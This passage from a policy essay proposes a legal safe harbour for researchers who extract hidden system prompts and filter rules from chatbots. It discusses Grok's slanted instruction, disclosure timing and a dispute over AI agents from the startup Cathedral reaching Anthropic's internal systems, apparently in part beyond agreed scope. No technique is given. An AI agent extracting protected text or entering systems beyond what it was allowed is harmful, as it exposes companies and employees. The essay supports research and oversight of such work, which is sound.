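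The practical objections don't apply well to a case like that one, because a company can always edit its own prompt, even if it may reasonably say it can't patch every jailbreak.

### Bills in Congress and the states

Companies can change their voluntary promises whenever they revise their policies, so some researchers have asked for government help. In the memo *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (June 2024) argued that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. The refusal of the copyright exemption in October 2024 closed one route to legal protection.

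Federal legislation has moved slowly. A tracker of selected AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026), last updated on 3 August, lists one enacted law. That law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, concerns intimate images published without consent.

Two prominent state bills would give legal protection to AI companies rather than researchers. California's SB 813 would have created a voluntary system in which outside panels test and certify AI models, and given participating companies some legal protection. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill did not fully advance in the 2025 session and that its backer, the nonprofit Fathom, planned a revised version for 2026. Illinois's SB 3444 would limit lawsuits against developers over disasters such as those causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, provided the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm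 intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

Certification could create more paid work for outside testers. But unlike a tester hired by a panel, a hobbyist who finds a strange line in a chatbot's prompt needs protection from the company.

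## How a safe harbour could treat extraction

A safe harbour for extraction can borrow many rules from security research, but it needs different ones for timing and publication. Companies wrote their disclosure policies for security bugs, which both the company and the researcher usually want fixed. But a researcher who extracts a hidden instruction may have found something the company put there on purpose. In that case there may be nothing to fix, and the company most wants to prevent publication.

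### When the finding is the company's own policy

The flaws that the security firm Alt Security described in November 2026 are ordinary bugs in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an Anthropic standard that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that fixes were available for the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. Withholding the details of an unfixed flaw protects the businesses that use the software from attackers who could exploit it.

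This reason for delay hardly applies to the instruction for Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Nobody could have used it to break into anything, and xAI could delete it in minutes. Until someone published it, users received slanted answers without knowing why.

*FLARE-AI* defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, security or undesirable effects. Grok's instruction fits this definition because xAI said it was inconsistent with the company's values. If xAI had defended the instruction, a researcher would have had to argue that it violated an implicit promise of honesty. A company could therefore influence whether a finding counts as a flaw just by defending what the researcher found.

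Extraction often reveals a real bug, the weakness that let the researcher obtain the text. A safe harbour could treat the method and the text separately. The researcher would report the method privately and keep it confidential for the usual period, but could publish the relevant text much sooner. The 2024 safe harbour proposal by Longpre and colleagues doesn't make this distinction, but making it would settle much of the disagreement about timing.

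### Credentials or conduct

A company that checks credentials in advance can tell a researcher from an attacker before testing starts. Morgan Reed, president of ACT | The App Association, made this argument at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). He said a tester who does not contact the company first is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker", and that a company's security staff should put up every barrier they can.

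But hobbyists and pseudonymous users recovered many of the important prompts, and few of them could have shown credentials. Whoever grants approval can also favour friendly researchers. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's programmes. This is weak evidence, but a company would obviously be tempted to favour friendly researchers, especially when the research may embarrass it.

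The conduct test in the 2024 proposal, which follows an earlier plan for social media research, is also the better rule for extraction. Registration could be optional. It would help a company avoid suspending researchers by mistake, but a journalist who wants to know what ordinary customers receive may have good reason not to register until their testing is over.

### Which acts to protect

The safe harbour should protect people who query a product through their own account or examine software on their own device, even if they have to decrypt it. It should not protect anyone who disrupts the service, takes over another person's account or enters the company's internal systems.

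The safe harbour would also have to exclude a product's own instructions, filter rules and settings from the confidential data that the 2024 proposal puts off limits.

False details are harder to deal with. Amit Elazari, head of the company OpenPolicy, told the hearing that auditors create fictional users with different attributes to test systems for bias. Giving a false age to see whether a chatbot's advice changes seems harmless, but a false medical licence number may give access to a service restricted to doctors. A sensible rule would protect false details only if they don't give the researcher access that an honest member of the public would lack.

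### Notice and delay

Telling the company before publishing is useful even when there is nothing to patch. The company can point out that the extracted text is out of date or was only an experiment. If it confirms the text, the finding becomes much stronger. It may also spot a password in the text that the researcher overlooked. The Hacking Policy Council argued in 2023 that companies should eventually get time to respond to reports of AI misalignment, as they do for security flaws.

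But notice also gives the company time to delete the line, deny that it existed and send a lawyer's letter. A long delay can also make the finding useless. Suppose a researcher discovers on 1 October 2026 that a chatbot has instructions to play down one party's scandals, and an election is due on 3 November. A 90-day delay would last until 30 December, and even 30 business days, the normal limit in the EU's Code of Practice, would last until about 12 November.

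Five business days would be a reasonable notice period for the text, with up to 90 days for the method. Five days would give the company time to comment, but not enough to delay publication until the public lost interest. The researcher in the example could then publish on 8 October, whether or not the company agreed. The five-day figure is a judgement and does not come from the 2024 proposal.

Before giving notice, the researcher should deposit a dated copy with a third party, such as a university library, to show that they had the text before the company could change anything. Ideally, another person should also repeat the extraction before notice is given, because a dated copy does not prove that the text is genuine.

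### Full text or excerpts

Publishing a complete prompt lets readers judge a line in context, but a small company whose product is mostly that prompt could lose a great deal when all of it is published to expose one bad sentence. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers had no settled norms on how much to release, and their proposal does not address hidden text specifically.

A fair default would be for the researcher to publish the relevant line with the surrounding passage and deposit the rest. During the notice period, the company could identify other passages that would help competitors or attackers, and explain why. The researcher could publish everything else and mark the gaps. If the company objected to the whole prompt, an independent reviewer would decide. The maker of a popular general chatbot would probably struggle to justify a blanket objection, since Anthropic already publishes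 much of Claude's prompt.

### Personal data and sensitive filter rules

The 2024 proposal's rule that researchers delete other people's data is right for stored conversations, but it works badly for a file of names that a chatbot refuses to write. Deleting the file would destroy the evidence, and publishing it could draw attention to people who had asked the company for privacy. The researcher could instead give the only copy to the reviewer, publish the number of names and the apparent reasons for blocking them, and identify only public figures or people who agree to be named.

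For most safety filters, the researcher could publish only a summary, which the same reviewer would check against the full list. But the safe harbour should let researchers publish in full any rules that suppress political speech.

Some tests can be illegal even with a company's permission. Possessing child sexual abuse images can be a crime whatever the person's intentions, so a researcher cannot simply collect them to test an image filter. Only one of the 12 reporting systems surveyed in *FLARE-AI* gave guidance on such material, according to Longpre and colleagues.

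### Use by competitors

Few companies would accept a safe harbour that helped rivals copy their products. Excluding all competitors would be simple, but it would shut out people with the skill and motive to check each other's claims. It could also shut out the many academics who have commercial interests. Such a ban might have excluded the 2024 test of Llama endpoints, because one of the researchers had co-founded a company in the study.

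Restricting what people do with the material would be better. Researchers with a commercial interest would have to declare it, publish their findings, and promise that neither they nor their employer would use the recovered text to build or sell a product. Such a promise is hard to enforce, because a competitor can use ideas from the text without copying its wording. In a dispute, a competitor should therefore have to prove that it kept the promise, while the company should have to prove misconduct by anyone else.

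### Accounts and disputes

Companies that adopted the technical safe harbour in the 2024 proposal would promise not to use possible harm to their own interests as a reason to limit research. This promise matters particularly for extraction, since a company's only objection to a study may be that it is embarrassing.

Copyright law can't provide this protection. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, who supported the AI research exemption, told the hearing that it would not stop companies from suspending accounts. He described a researcher who loses an account while studying discrimination and opens another with a new email address, credit card and IP address. Steven Englund, who represented film, music, games and news organisations, replied that limits on multiple accounts help share a service's capacity, and that people who exceed them may be taking capacity from other users.

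If the safe harbour protected people who evade bans, a company could not keep out an attacker who claimed to be doing research. But researchers need some remedy, because otherwise the company could end any study it disliked. The company should be able to suspend an account immediately but have to restore it or justify the suspension within, say, ten business days. If it did neither, the researcher could open a new account without losing protection.

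The independent reviewers that Longpre and colleagues suggest for account appeals could also rule on good faith, disputed passages and competitors' promises. Companies have some claim to decide these disputes themselves, because they hold the logs and would be harmed if they let an attacker back in, but they would be judging someone who may be about to embarrass them. They could pay for the review panel, but should not choose its members for each case.

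The table shows which of these rules come from the 2024 proposal. The others are inferred from the cases rather than taken from a published plan.

| Question | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Anyone whose conduct meets the conditions | 2024 proposal |
| Which acts? | Testing through one's own account or device, without disruption | 2024 proposal; explicit cover for prompts, filters and decryption is an addition |
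| How long a delay? | Five business days for the text, up to 90 days for the method | The 90 days are from the 2024 proposal; the shorter period is an addition |
| How much text? | The relevant passage, then anything the company cannot justify withholding | Addition |
| Sensitive material? | A summary that a reviewer checks, except for political filter rules | Addition |
| Competitors? | Declared interests, publication and no commercial use | Addition |
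| Accounts? | Quick suspension, then a fair appeal | 2024 proposal; the ten-day limit is an addition |
| Disputes? | An independent panel | Adapted from the 2024 proposal's account reviews |

### A prompt, a phone and a rival

Suppose Ana finds that her chatbot has instructions to recommend the company's own insurance. She used an ordinary account, so the rules protect her. She deposits a copy, tells the company, and publishes the passage five business days later without explaining how she got it. The company may fix the weakness she used but may not close her account. If the model turns out to have invented the text, she should keep her protection as long as she was open about her evidence and its limits.

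Jonas decrypts a filter on his own phone and finds that it blocks one party's slogans. He can publish the rules that block the slogans in full and summarise any that deal with dangerous content. He puts no load on the company's servers, but decrypting the files exposes him to more legal risk in the US than Ana faces, so he would gain more from a company's promise not to sue under Section 1201. The promise would not bind another firm that had supplied the filter, and it would not cover sharing his decryption tool if it also worked on other companies' software.

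A rival that uses a false medical licence to reach a doctors-only chatbot would not qualify for the safe harbour. OpenEvidence accused Pathway's co-founder of something similar, but Pathway said he was a real doctor and had used his own name. In a dispute like that, a panel would first have to check the registration record. The safe harbour should not excuse a false licence even if the rival found that the chatbot favoured one manufacturer's drugs. Otherwise anyone could break into a restricted service and hope to find something that justified it. The rival could still take the evidence to a regulator, at its own legal risk.

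### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

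Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and basic user account records. It said the researchers had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights, and had earlier tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

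The test took place under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, but Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic said Cathedral had not disclosed all of its activity and had overstated the national security implications. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice. Both accounts became public mainly through the Washington Post, which had reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report.

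The flaw appears to have been serious. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, read the draft at the newspaper's request and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

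An extraction safe harbour should not cover Cathedral's work, however important the flaw was, because its agents entered systems that were not part of any AI product and reached information about employees. Ordinary security disclosure suits the case much better, since there were flaws to repair and publishing the details early could have endangered the suppliers' other customers. Anthropic also could not authorise tests of a supplier's own servers, so a company's programme should specify which outside software researchers may test.

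Cathedral's claims about severity warrant some caution because it sells security tools and, as Yildirim notes, one founder, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic. Under a conduct rule, though, the outcome would depend on which records the agents opened and whether Cathedral reported them all. An independent panel could probably settle both questions from the two sides' logs. AI agents can open many files in a few hours, so anyone who uses them should have to keep a complete log and set strict limits in advance.

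### Three objections

Bad actors may claim the protection, but for extraction they would gain little, because they would have to tell the company what they had found and how. Longpre and colleagues cite an argument that a safe harbour based on later proof of good conduct enables no more misuse than having no safe harbour. That seems slightly optimistic, because an attacker could waste the panel's time with appeals, and a rival could publish an article as cover for copying a prompt. Immediate suspension and the heavier burden of proof on competitors would limit the damage but not prevent it entirely.

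Publication may also weaken safeguards, even if the researcher withholds the method. Someone who reads a safety instruction learns what the company is worried about and how it worded the rule. For most prompts this risk seems acceptable, since determined attackers can often extract the text anyway, but it is harder to accept for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The public would learn little from that filter's exact wording, so if the risk is unclear, the reviewer should side with the company.

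A law requiring companies to publish their prompts might serve the public better than any safe harbour. Nobody would have to risk an account to read a prompt, and readers would get texts marked with their dates, rather than whatever hobbyists happened to recover. But somebody would still have to check that the published text was complete, as the line missing from xAI's repository showed. Regulators could do some of this checking, but they would struggle to keep up with hundreds of products whose prompts can change in minutes. The law would probably also exempt many filter rules, for good reasons. Researchers would need to extract much less, but they would still need protection when they checked whether a company had left something out.
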